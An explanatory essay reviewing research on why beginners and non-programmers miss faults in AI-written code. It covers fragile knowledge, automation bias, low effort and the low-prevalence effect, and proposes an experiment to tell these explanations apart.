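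Part of that knowledge is knowing what kinds of faults programs tend to have. Freeman, in *The Organization and Character of Programmers' Knowledge Concerning Software Bugs*, compared six professionals, ten undergraduate programmers and nine people with no programming experience on a memory task about bugs. People with more expertise generally recalled more, faster and more accurately. The differences between professionals and students weren't statistically significant, but samples this small could easily miss a real difference. Professionals remembered items in larger groups than students or non-programmers did, and the less experienced participants relied more on surface features of the material.

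In a second experiment, 50 professionals and 54 students sorted descriptions of thirty bugs into piles. Only the professionals made a coherent group of interface bugs, which arise where parts of a program meet. For example, one part might pass a 20% discount as 20 to another that expects 0.2. Each part can look correct by itself, so a reader has to think of checking them together. Students with more than four years of experience sorted the bugs much as professionals did, which suggests that this way of thinking about bugs takes far longer than a first course to develop.

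Freeman's first experiment is unusual in including people who had never programmed, but it tested memory for bugs, which is very different from finding them. The results suggest that non-programmers lack an organised store of common faults to look for. The experiment didn't measure how many faults they would miss in a real program, or how many they could find by running it.

### What to expect of a beginner given unfamiliar code

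Suppose a shop owner who has just finished a programming course asks an AI for a program that counts the customers who appear on both of two mailing lists, and gets the loop that skips the first entry. The owner will probably see that it counts matches, and may well stop there, as the student who answered 3 did. A fault in a single simple line should be easier to find than one that depends on where a loop stops or on how two procedures exchange data. If the owner does notice a wrong total, the debugging research suggests they may make a hasty repair that fixes only that total.

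These results can't be used to estimate how often non-experts would find faults in AI-written code, because the students weren't acting as reviewers. The question about matching numbers didn't say what the code was supposed to do, so a student could correctly answer 2 without suspecting a fault. Most students also may not have been warned that the code might behave unexpectedly. The student who answered 3 understood the code's purpose but misjudged its behaviour. Given a specification and the actual output of 2, that student might have found the fault.

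## The argument from students to reviewers

The case for expecting fragile knowledge to make non-expert reviewers miss faults rests on four premises:

1. Students often fail to use programming knowledge outside the tasks on which they learnt it.
2. Finding an unannounced fault in AI-written code is a task of that unfamiliar kind.
3. Non-expert reviewers' relevant knowledge is like students' knowledge.
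4. Finding the fault requires that knowledge.

If all four hold, we should expect non-expert reviewers to miss faults that their own knowledge could have revealed. A reviewer who misses a fault because they never learnt the relevant instruction doesn't support this prediction, since nothing they knew could have revealed the fault.

The argument is also inconclusive, because students could fail on many unfamiliar tasks and still review code well. Its strength depends largely on how closely reviewing resembles what they practised.

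### From exercises to reviews

Transfer means applying what was learnt on one kind of task to a different kind. Robins and colleagues report no evidence that learning to program improves general problem solving, although it may improve closely related skills, such as turning word problems into equations. Transfer can fail even between similar tasks, as it did for the students who could write a swap but not explain one. There is good evidence that students sometimes fail to transfer what they know. The claim that they often fail is closer to a guess, because most studies count wrong answers without checking whether students could have corrected them with a hint.

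Reviewing may be an unfamiliar task partly because the reviewer isn't told that there is a fault. Students doing a debugging exercise know that something is wrong, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether to look for a fault, and then where. Robins and colleagues describe a model by Ruven Brooks in which expert readers guess what a program does and then look for familiar features of the code that confirm or refute the guess. Reviewers who wrote the request start with a strong guess. In the faulty word-reversing function, the instructions to reverse and to sort both seem to confirm that guess, and nothing prompts the reviewer to look for an extra step.

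But some AI-written code looks just like a course exercise, and some courses now teach students to check it. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-year assignment in Auckland in which software planted small faults in correct AI-written code. Students who did it practised something much closer to reviewing, although their teachers warned them about mistakes and the software showed them tests that the code failed. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about how most people currently learn programming, and it could stop being true.

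### What a non-programmer could leave unused

Beginners fit premise 3 well, since they are students or recently were. But non-programmers have no programming knowledge, fragile or otherwise, so the inference doesn't apply to them as an argument about programming knowledge.

One reply is that reviewers' expertise in their own field can also be inert. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of AI-written data analyses. One analysis was meant to explain sudden peaks in sales but didn't consider holidays. Most participants didn't notice, although people in marketing presumably know that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu conclude that participants had difficulty applying their expertise or critical thinking in an unfamiliar technical setting.

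That sounds a lot like inert knowledge, but Virk and Liu didn't test it with a hint, such as asking what else was going on in the weeks with high sales. Some participants may have thought of holidays but not considered the omission worth reporting. Virk and Liu also suspect a different explanation, that some weren't interested enough to engage deeply with the methods.

The reply also changes the argument, because a marketer may have planned around holidays for years, while a student may have used `[::-1]` twice. Showing that the student's knowledge transfers badly gives little reason to think the marketer's does too. Research on programming students therefore suggests the hypothesis that non-programmers' expertise is inert, but support for it has to come from studies of people like the marketer.

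### Finding a fault without reading the code

The main objection to premise 4 is that people can check a program's output without reading its code. Robins and colleagues cite Leon Winslow's observation that most undergraduates can average a list of numbers, but fewer than half can write a loop to do it. Those who can't write the loop can still tell that a program is wrong when it gives 7.5 as the average of 2, 4 and 9, because they can work out that the answer is 5.

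So premise 4 is false whenever a fault shows up in an output that the reviewer sees and can check. It is more plausible for side effects, such as overwriting the original list of words, and for faults that appear only with inputs the reviewer wouldn't think to try. For example, a program that adds up a shop's takings but skips negative numbers gives the right total for every week without a refund.

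A programmer might try a negative number out of habit. The shop's owner could arrive at the same test by thinking of refunds, but might not think of them while looking at a program, despite handling them every week. Premise 4 can therefore be revised to answer the objection if it says only that finding the fault requires some knowledge the reviewer has. This version is much easier to accept. But that knowledge is now often knowledge of the shop, so the argument depends on its weakest assumption, that the owner's expertise is like a student's grasp of Python.

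### Other reasons for missing a fault

Absent knowledge is one rival explanation of missed faults. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer with this bias may be able to trace the word-reversing function but see no need to, because they assume the AI got it right. Zi and colleagues suspected automation bias in their students, who often predicted the output that the description called for instead of the one the code produced. But a student who couldn't read the code might give the same answer by guessing from the description.

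A reviewer may also make little effort. This differs from automation bias because the reviewer can think a fault is likely and still decide that looking for it isn't worth the time. Asking reviewers how likely the code is to be wrong would help separate the two, since a trusting reviewer should say "hardly at all", while a busy one might say "one in five". Low effort can be reasonable if the program only sorts the guest list for a party.

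Finally, the reviewer may have an unclear idea of what the program should do, and so have no reason to object to "dog, cat". *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) describes a study of beginners' failed requests for code. Replacing informal wording with the correct technical terms usually didn't fix them. Requests were more likely to succeed if they included information such as the inputs, the outputs and the edge cases (unusual inputs like an empty list). This shows that beginners often leave important parts of the specification out of their requests. It doesn't show that they had no idea of those parts, because they may have known what should happen with an empty list and not thought to mention it, which would again be inert knowledge.

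These explanations overlap with fragile knowledge as defined so far. A reviewer who can trace code but doesn't bother, or trusts the AI too much to try, has knowledge and fails to use it. If every such case counts as fragile knowledge, automation bias and low effort are just causes of it, and the argument's conclusion becomes very easy to satisfy. The explanations are easier to compare under a stricter definition, which only covers cases where the reviewer is willing to look for a fault and knows what the program should do, but the relevant programming knowledge doesn't come to mind.

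### What each explanation predicts

Different things should help a reviewer who has been missing faults, depending on which explanation is right. The table gives rough predictions for each explanation taken alone. "Help" means raising the hit rate by more than the false-alarm rate. In the last row, the test has already revealed the fault, so "help" means helping the reviewer find its cause.

| What the reviewer gets | Fragile knowledge | Absent knowledge | Automation bias | Low effort | Unclear specification |
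|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general hint | Helps a lot | No help | Helps a little | Helps a little | No help |
| A warning that the code may be wrong | Helps a little | No help | Helps a lot | Helps a little | No help |
| Payment for faults found | Helps a little | No help | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Helps a little |
| The same code in a familiar style | Helps a lot | Helps only if the notation was the problem | No help | Helps a little | No help |
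| A failing test | Helps a lot | Little help | Helps a lot | Helps a lot | Helps a lot |

A general hint here is a question that asks what the code does without teaching any programming or mentioning a fault. It should help reviewers whose knowledge is inert but not those whose knowledge is absent, and it doesn't tell them what the program ought to do. It may help a busy reviewer slightly by showing where to look. The question might also make a trusting reviewer suspicious, so an experimenter should ask similar questions about correct programs.

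A warning that code may contain faults gives a trusting reviewer a reason to check it. It helps someone with fragile knowledge less, because it doesn't tell them which piece of knowledge to use, although it might prompt them to trace the code. Reviewers who can't read the code, or don't know what it should do, may respond by rejecting more programs, but they will reject correct ones as readily as faulty ones. Zi and colleagues had reminded their students that the code might contain faults, so either the students trusted the code too much for a reminder to change their minds, or automation bias wasn't the main problem.

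Payment should help most when the reviewer could find the fault but hadn't thought it worth the effort. It might also lead some reviewers to find out what the program is for, or to search long enough to remember something they had forgotten. But the scheme has to penalise false alarms. If ten programs out of twenty are faulty and each fault found earns a dollar, a reviewer who rejects all twenty earns ten dollars without reading anything. Deducting a dollar for each correct program rejected reduces that to zero. Virk and Liu warned their participants and offered a $6 bonus to the three best performers, but participants still missed serious flaws. Everyone got the same offer, so the study can't show how much it helped.

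Rewriting the code in a familiar style should help if the reviewer's knowledge is tied to the form in which they learnt it. Robins and colleagues describe an experiment by Widowski and Eyferth in which experts read conventional programs in long stretches and unusual programs in short, frequent ones, while novices read both kinds in the same way. If novices don't adapt to unusual code, changing the code is a sensible alternative, though not for non-programmers, who have no familiar style. But a familiar style also helps someone who never learnt the unfamiliar notation, so an improvement after rewriting is hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewer's course covered.

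Once a test has failed, the reviewer no longer has to suspect a fault, decide whether to look for one or work out the right output for that input. Almost every explanation of why people miss unannounced faults therefore predicts that they will do much better after seeing a failing test. The exception is a lack of knowledge, because someone who can't read the code will still struggle to find the cause. The students in Pădurean and colleagues' study usually repaired the planted faults after seeing a failing test. This suggests that most of them had the necessary knowledge, but it is compatible with all the other explanations.

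### An imagined reviewer

As an illustration, suppose that Ruth, who owns a café and finished a Python course last spring, asks an AI to add up a week's takings. The list `sales` holds seven numbers, from Monday to Sunday: 310, 290, 305, 330, 350, 420 and 395. The program contains this line:

```
total = sum(sales[0:6])
```

The notation `[0:6]` selects the part of a list from position 0 to just before position 6, so it leaves out Sunday. The program returns 2005 when the right total is 2400, and 2005 looks like an ordinary week's total. On her course, Ruth used `[0:3]` to take the first three letters of a word, so she has learnt what she needs to find the fault. But she reads the line, sees that it adds up the sales, and accepts it.

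If fragile knowledge is the reason non-experts miss faults, a warning won't help much. After a warning, Ruth rereads the line, checks the spelling of `sales` and accepts the line again. An offer of ten dollars gets her to spend another five minutes on the brackets, but she still misses the fault. Then someone asks her which days go into the total. She remembers that `[0:3]` gave three letters, works out that `[0:6]` must give six days, and finds the fault.

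The same program in a style she knows better might have worked too:

```
total = 0
for i in range(0, 6):
    total = total + sales[i]
```

Ruth's course had many loops like this, and she remembers that `range(0, 6)` counts from 0 to 5. A failing test would also have helped. With takings of 100 every day, the total should be 700, but the program returns 600. She would see that a day is missing and recheck the brackets.

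Ruth would have behaved differently under the rival explanations. If she had simply trusted the AI, the warning would probably have been enough. If she had been too busy to check, the money would probably have been enough. If the café had just started opening on Sundays, she might not have decided whether Sunday belonged in the weekly total, and questions about the code would not have settled that. If she had never learnt the bracket notation, she would have guessed at the question about days, and the loop would have helped only because it avoids the brackets.

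In that last case, the failing test is less informative than it seems, because Ruth could guess, change the 6 to a 7, and get 700 without understanding the code.

A real experiment couldn't put one person through all five rows with the same program, because someone who has found the fault can't miss it again. It would need to assign different people to each kind of help, or give each person several programs with comparable faults. The clearest evidence for fragile knowledge would be a large improvement from a general hint among reviewers who already had a warning and a good reason to try.

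### The missing experiment

No study seems to have used hints to measure how fragile people's programming knowledge is and then tested the same people as reviewers. *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* (2024) comes close to the first step. It examined an AI system that gave novices hints at four levels of detail while they solved programming problems. But the two most detailed levels contained code, averaging 12 and 7 lines, and sometimes covered more than one step of the solution. That is too much help for a test of fragile knowledge.

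The missing experiment would first need to establish which pieces of knowledge each person uses unprompted, which they use only after a weak hint, and which they cannot use after any hint. The same people would then review correct and faulty programs, where finding each fault requires one of those pieces. If fragile knowledge explains the missed faults, people should miss many that require knowledge they had needed a hint to use, and a general hint should help them find those faults but not the ones that require knowledge they lack.

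Whichever part participants do first could affect their results in the other. Hints given before the review refresh the knowledge that is supposed to be inert, so participants might review better than they otherwise would. Reviewing first avoids this, but the programs may remind participants of things they had forgotten, which would make their knowledge look firmer in the hint test. Half the participants could start with each part, and a delay of a few weeks between the two would reduce both effects.

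## How a reviewer's situation differs from a student's

It is safer to apply studies of students to reviewers the more a review resembles a programming exercise. The two situations differ in at least eight ways, some of which make faults easier to find.

| Difference | Student doing an exercise | Reviewer of AI-written code | Effect on finding faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the code | The student | An AI assistant | Harder |
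| Aim | To learn | To get a usable result | Easier if the fault affects the result, otherwise harder |
| Knowledge of the task | From the exercise sheet | From the reviewer's own work | Easier |
| Feedback | Quick and reliable | Late or absent | Harder |
| Size of the program | Usually small | Often much larger | Harder |
| Time | Limited by the course | Up to the reviewer | Easier, if the reviewer uses it |
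| Help | Teachers who know the answer | The AI that wrote the code | Usually harder |
| Faults | Common | Rarer as AI improves | Harder |

These are typical cases. A student who checks AI-written coursework, for example, falls somewhere between the two.

### Who wrote the code

People seem to find more faults in code they wrote than in code an AI wrote for them, and fewest in code they have never seen. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each participant was given three small tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They wrote one program themselves, used an AI chatbot for another, and only read the description of the third.

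The participants' programs had to pass a set of tests. The experimenter then planted four faults in each, for example by swapping a plus for a minus or changing a number by one, and planted five in a ready-made program for the third task. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without running it.

| | Self-written code | AI-generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
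| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants found about 11% more faults in self-written code than in generated code (124 of 140, against 112) and finished about 20% faster. When Oertel and colleagues compared the time per fault found, the difference between self-written and generated code was only just statistically significant. The difference between generated and unseen code was much clearer, so people learn something about a program by prompting for it and fitting the code into their project.

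The chatbot also cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15. On tasks this small, that saving was much larger than the extra thirty seconds participants spent looking for faults, but they also missed more faults.

Memory explains much of the advantage of self-written code. Participants said they recognised 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in generated code. This helped only because the experimenter had altered code that used to work. A fault in real AI-written code is usually there from the start, so the reviewer has no correct version to remember. Memory could even do harm, since people who wrote a faulty line may remember it as correct. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much authorship helps with original mistakes. Some of the benefit should still carry over, because five participants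 said the errors they had made while programming taught them where to look.

Oertel and colleagues also measured how much of each final program came from the chatbot and how much of the task description the participant had copied into the prompts. Participants who scored high on either measure needed more time per fault, and those who scored high on both did especially badly. This analysis was unplanned, and participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have differed from the others in other ways.

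A non-programmer who gets a whole program from one prompt and never opens the code most resembles the participants who read code they had not seen before. Those participants missed a third of the faults even though they could read Java and knew the code contained faults. A non-programmer who tried to find the same faults by reading would presumably do much worse.

But writing code doesn't guarantee understanding it. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, asked 291 engineering students to write a program that averages rainfall readings. Each student then answered two or three simple multiple-choice questions about their program, and 27% got at least one wrong. Some of these mistakes may have been about terminology, because students who couldn't pick out the variable names in their code did as well in the course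 as those who could. But students who misjudged what a line was for, or how the program reached its error-handling code, tended to earn fewer points. Some of the wrong answers may also reflect absent knowledge rather than the fragile knowledge in the paper's title.

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that people who don't understand an unfamiliar program usually fail when they try to change it by hand, whereas someone who approves an AI's change after it passes the tests may never discover their misunderstanding. The rainfall exercise shows that some misunderstandings go unnoticed even when people program by hand, at least in small programs.

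### Do reviewers improve with practice?

Students do exercises partly to get better at programming. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives reason to doubt that people who review a lot of AI-written code will improve in the same way. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several jobs at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could produce complete solutions. Afterwards they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

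The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin suspect this is because the AI group had less practice with errors. The typical participant with AI ran into one error during the tasks, while the typical participant without it ran into three. Some of those errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of errors separately from AI use.

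Scores also varied widely with how participants used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the scores are weak evidence that a particular way of using AI would help everybody.

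The participants could already program, but the quiz covered a library that was new to them, so the AI group mostly lacked knowledge they had never acquired. Someone who learns a new tool mainly by delegating may have a smaller amount of fragile knowledge than a student, because they have learnt less. They would then miss faults because they never learnt what they needed to find them.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied what people know about a program after building it with AI. They had 54 computing students make a website for a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent, which edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own websites.

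| Question | Correct with the agent | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed in this way? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first question, so the agent group barely recognised their own code. But a reviewer seldom needs to know which of two equivalent versions a program contains. The last question is the most relevant to finding faults, because it asks what altered code would do. The groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this question may have been too easy, although about a quarter of the answers were wrong. The results are good evidence that the agent group knew less about what was in their code and what it was for, but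 much weaker evidence that they would have missed more faults.

In both groups, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better. With the agent, however, students with weak backgrounds produced first versions about as good as those of stronger students. A working website is therefore weak evidence that the person who made it with an agent could review its code.

Each of these studies lasted an hour or two, so neither can show what happens after hundreds of reviews. People who build many programs with AI may well get better at describing what they want and at noticing when a result looks odd. Getting better at finding silent faults is harder, because they have to find out about the ones they missed.

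### Feedback

Students can get a lot of feedback on their code. In Lehtinen and colleagues' rainfall exercise, four automatic tests checked each submission and showed any difference between the expected and actual output. Students could resubmit up to nine times and ask teaching assistants for hints.

Suppose a farmer asks an AI for a similar program. The farmer's rain gauge records -1 on days when it is frozen, and the program should leave those days out. For the readings 4, 0, -1 and 5, the average should be 3 millimetres, but the program includes the -1 and returns 2. A test in the course would have shown the student both numbers, but the farmer sees only the 2, which is a believable amount of rain.

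Unless something later reveals the mistake, the farmer will remember this as a program that worked. If this happened repeatedly, the farmer would trust the AI more without getting better at reviewing its code. Other faults do produce feedback, sometimes late. A program that crashes is hard to overlook, and a customer billed too much will probably complain, though one billed too little may not.

Without feedback, reviewers have to judge for themselves how well they understand a program. Spinellis worries that they will overestimate this, especially if they have little experience. The two studies of people's own programs are somewhat reassuring, because in both, participants who said they understood their code better generally did better when the researchers tested them. But these participants had programming training and were rating small programs they had just made. Also, reviewers who know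 they don't understand the code may still have no idea whether it contains a fault.

### The aim of the work and knowledge of the task

The farmer only needs the program to work, whereas a student's exercise has partly failed if the program works but the student can't say why. The farmer can therefore ignore faults that will never affect the result, which makes the review easier in one respect. If the gauge only ever produces numbers, it doesn't matter that the program crashes when someone types a word. But a reviewer who cares only about today's result has little reason to look for a fault that will appear next winter.

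Students who use AI in their coursework also think about whether its output suits their purpose. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students in Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students reported stepping in 172 times, for instance by editing the output or changing the prompt. They described a problem of fitness for purpose in 74.4% of these cases and a problem of correctness in only 16.9%. Problems of fitness included answers that were too general or went beyond the project's scope. One student designing a process for a medical device found the AI's answer too general and gave it more detail about the device.

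These figures suggest that beginners can judge whether AI output suits its purpose even when they don't identify an error in it. They don't show that errors were rare. The students rated 82.2% of the outputs as perfect, but Shakiba and Chaffey didn't check those ratings independently. Students also had to describe what they did about an output only if they had rated it as flawed, so rating it as perfect meant less writing. The course concentrated on requirements and design, with little conventional programming, so much of what the students judged wasn't code.

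Reviewers who know their own field should have an advantage over students in judging whether a program is fit for its purpose. The farmer knows what -1 means on this gauge, which knowing Python wouldn't reveal. But the student had an exercise sheet that required the program to ignore negative numbers and anything that isn't a number, and to return 0 if no usable readings remain. The farmer has no such list and has to think of the frozen days unprompted, as the shop owner has to think of refunds.

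### Size, time and help

Each program in Oertel and colleagues' experiment was one short piece of code. Participants took about four minutes to look through a program they hadn't seen before, and they missed a third of its faults. At that pace, a program with a hundred such pieces would take almost seven hours, not counting the time needed to look for faults in how the pieces work together. Students find those interactions particularly hard to follow.

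AI can also make the program longer than the reviewer would have made it. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the file with most of the game's logic averaged 125 lines in the agent group and 83 in the chatbot group. The agent group completed more of the task, which probably explains part of the difference. Among students who used the agent, those with shorter code tended to understand it better.

A reviewer could use the time the AI saves to check its work, but the participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment mostly didn't. Of the 35, 27 ran the supplied tests on their AI-generated program, only slightly more than the 25 who ran them on the program they had written. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. Two students in Balepur and colleagues' study said they felt no need to review the agent's changes because they could see a preview of the website. Looking at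 the preview may be enough for a game, but it would be a poor way to check an invoice program, because the page can look right when the total is wrong.

Students who get stuck can ask a teacher, who usually knows the right answer and can offer a hint that brings back something they half remember. The reviewer's most convenient source of help is the AI that wrote the code, but if it misunderstood the request, its explanation may rest on the same misunderstanding. The evidence on whether such explanations help is mixed. The developers who questioned the assistant about its code did well on Shen and Tamkin's quiz, but the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent to explain their project averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as the 65% averaged by students who copied the task's instructions into their prompts. Both comparisons involve too few people to settle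 the question.

### When faults are rare

A student's first attempt at a program often contains a fault, and a debugging exercise always does. A good AI assistant may write many correct programs for every faulty one. Each program is then safer to accept, but looking for faults is less rewarding.

Let p be the share of programs that are faulty, H the reviewer's hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The reviewer accepts a share 1 − H of the faulty programs and a share 1 − F of the correct ones. Out of all programs, p(1 − H) are therefore faulty and accepted, and (1 − p)(1 − F) are correct and accepted. The share of accepted programs that are faulty is:

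p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

By the same reasoning, the share of flagged programs that are faulty is:

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. These rates are invented for illustration. The table shows the results for 1,000 programs.

| | 5% of programs are faulty | 1% of programs are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs flagged | 15 | 3 |
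| Faulty programs accepted | 35 | 7 |
| Correct programs flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Correct programs accepted | 855 | 891 |
| Share of accepted programs that are faulty | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Share of flagged programs that are faulty | 13.6% | 2.9% |

Accepted programs are much less likely to be faulty in the second column, but review explains little of the difference, since accepting everything would have given fault rates of 5% and 1%. The number of false alarms for each fault found also rises from about 6 to 33. A reviewer who investigates 33 correct programs for every faulty one may well decide to stop looking. That could be sensible if each fault wastes a few minutes, but if each costs thousands of dollars, finding three in a thousand programs may still be worth the effort.

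The calculation keeps the hit rate and false-alarm rate fixed, but in practice both tend to fall when what people are looking for becomes rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Training doesn't remove the problem, which also affects radiologists and airport baggage screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

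The effect can be large even when targets aren't extremely rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. They also made fewer false alarms as cancerous cells became rarer.

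Suppose the imagined code reviewer reacts the same way when only 1% of programs are faulty, so the hit rate halves to 0.15 and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.03. The share of accepted programs that are faulty rises only from 0.8% to 0.9%. The share of flagged programs that are faulty also rises, from 2.9% to 4.8%, so the reviewer wastes less effort per fault found. To the reviewer, being less vigilant seems to work quite well, even though they catch half as many faults.

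Looking at a picture for a few seconds is very different from working out what a program does, so these effects may differ in size for code. Their direction is more likely to be the same, because studies of people who supervise machines have found something similar. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which reviews some of this research, reports that people are more likely to monitor a system too little when it is highly reliable. In one study it describes, people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but still did worse than people doing the task by hand.

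Feedback can make people even more reluctant to report rare targets. In experiments with blood-cell images in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), both novices and experts became more reluctant when they learnt after each image whether they had been right, but not when they got no feedback. This is probably because feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find.

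The feedback a code reviewer gets could be worse than either, because a program with a silent fault looks correct if the reviewer misses the fault. In the first column of the table, 50 of the 1,000 programs are faulty. If the reviewer learns only about the 15 they flagged, faults will seem to affect 1.5% of programs rather than 5%.

One remedy is to show reviewers more faults than they would normally see. Epping and colleagues tried this on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. Only a fifth of the images without feedback showed cancerous cells, and people missed fewer of these when half of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells. A company could likewise slip programs with known faults into its employees' reviews, much as the teachers in Auckland planted faults in their students' assignments.

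Making people more suspicious is less useful if they can't tell good code from bad. In an experiment with mammograms, Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they got no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without.

Faults may also be less rare than they seem if people ask for larger programs as AI improves. Suppose each part of a program has a 1% chance of containing a fault, independently of the others. A program with twenty parts then has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who has learnt from dozens of small programs that the AI is almost always right could easily trust a large one just as much.

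## Beginners reading and repairing AI-written code

The beginners tested by Zi and colleagues usually couldn't work out what a piece of AI-written code did, but the students in Pădurean and colleagues' assignment quickly repaired most of the faults that software had inserted into such code. These results are compatible because Pădurean and colleagues showed their students a failing test, whereas Zi and colleagues left theirs to find out whether the code was right.

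### Predicting what the code returns

Zi and colleagues recruited 32 students at Northeastern University in Boston who had finished an introductory data science course taught in Python and no other computing course. Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. Each task began with another beginner's description of a function and one example input with its output. The student predicted what the function should return for three more inputs. The student then read code that an AI model had written for the same problem and predicted what it would return for the same inputs in a different order. Students could enter "ERROR" if they expected the code to crash. Finally, they saw the right answers and wrote about what had happened.

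Students passed each part of a task only if they got all three predictions right.

| | Code right | Code wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description right | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Description wrong | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Total | 52 | 108 | 160 |

Students succeeded on 59.3% of the descriptions and 32.5% of the code. Even when they understood the description, they understood the code only 42% of the time. The strict scoring lowers all these figures. When predictions are counted individually, about 81% of those based on descriptions and about 45% of those based on code were correct.

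Each of the five problems had eight versions of the code, half correct and half faulty. Students did far better on the correct versions. Comments in the code, loops, and how often a student used AI for programming made no detectable difference, although an experiment with 32 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Students who grew up without English were worse at understanding the descriptions, but not detectably worse at reading the code.

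The better results on correct code don't show that students understood it. Correct code returns what the description asks for, so a student can get full marks by repeating the earlier answers without reading the code. This shortcut fails on faulty code whenever one of the inputs exposes the fault. The 32.5% figure may therefore overstate how often students could read the code.

### Why the predictions failed

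After the tasks, 18 of the 32 students (56.3%) reported that the code contained features of Python they didn't know. Thirteen mentioned unfamiliar library functions, and seven had trouble with more basic ideas. One of the seven thought recursion, a standard technique in which a function calls itself, was a mistake and predicted an error for every input.

Much of this looks like absent knowledge. One student wrote about `[::-1]`, "I have never seen two colons used like that before". The AI model tended to write compact Python, as experienced programmers do, while first courses usually teach longer forms that work in many languages. For example, these two pieces of code both double every number in a list:

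```
doubled = [2 * n for n in numbers]
```

```
doubled = []
for n in numbers:
    doubled.append(2 * n)
```

A student who has met only the second form understands the operation but doesn't know the notation. One student in the experiment said they would have put the `for` part first because that was how the class had learnt it. Another found a one-line program hard to understand but said it was readable "after looking further into it". That student may have remembered something half forgotten, which would make it inert knowledge, or may have worked out the notation on the spot. Even a student's statement that they have "never seen" a notation is weaker evidence than a record of what the course covered, since people forget lessons.

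The evidence for automation bias is that, at least once, 29 students (90.6%) gave a wrong output for the code that matched their answer for the description. This would usually be the output the description called for. Zi and colleagues had told the students the code might contain faults and that the point of the study was to find them. Only three students said they had assumed the code would work as described.

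The 90.6% figure may overstate how common the habit was. Each student made fifteen predictions about code. If students had only a 15% chance of repeating a wrong answer on each prediction, independently of the others, about 91% of them would do so at least once. The count can also include students who misread the description of a correct program and made the same mistake twice.

Students may also repeat an answer for reasons other than trust. Some may be guessing because they can't read the code, and others may be saving effort, since these students received $40 whatever they answered. Nineteen students said they mainly checked the code by tracing it, and half of the students noticed at some point that a program was wrong, which is evidence against blind trust.

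The experiment collected data that could help to separate these explanations. Students rated their confidence after each set of predictions, and a trusting student should be more confident in a repeated wrong answer than one who is guessing. If the repeated answers cluster on code with features that the student called unfamiliar, absent knowledge is probably the main cause.

Trust and effort are hard to separate in other settings too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

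A lack of knowledge may lead people to trust the AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) analysed 43 senior software engineering students' accounts of a semester-long team project. Those who felt unprepared let the AI make decisions and stopped checking code they couldn't evaluate. This is weak evidence about causes because it relies on the researchers' interpretation of the students' own accounts. But if the accounts are right, some missed faults result from both a lack of knowledge and automation bias, and it makes little sense to attribute them to only one.

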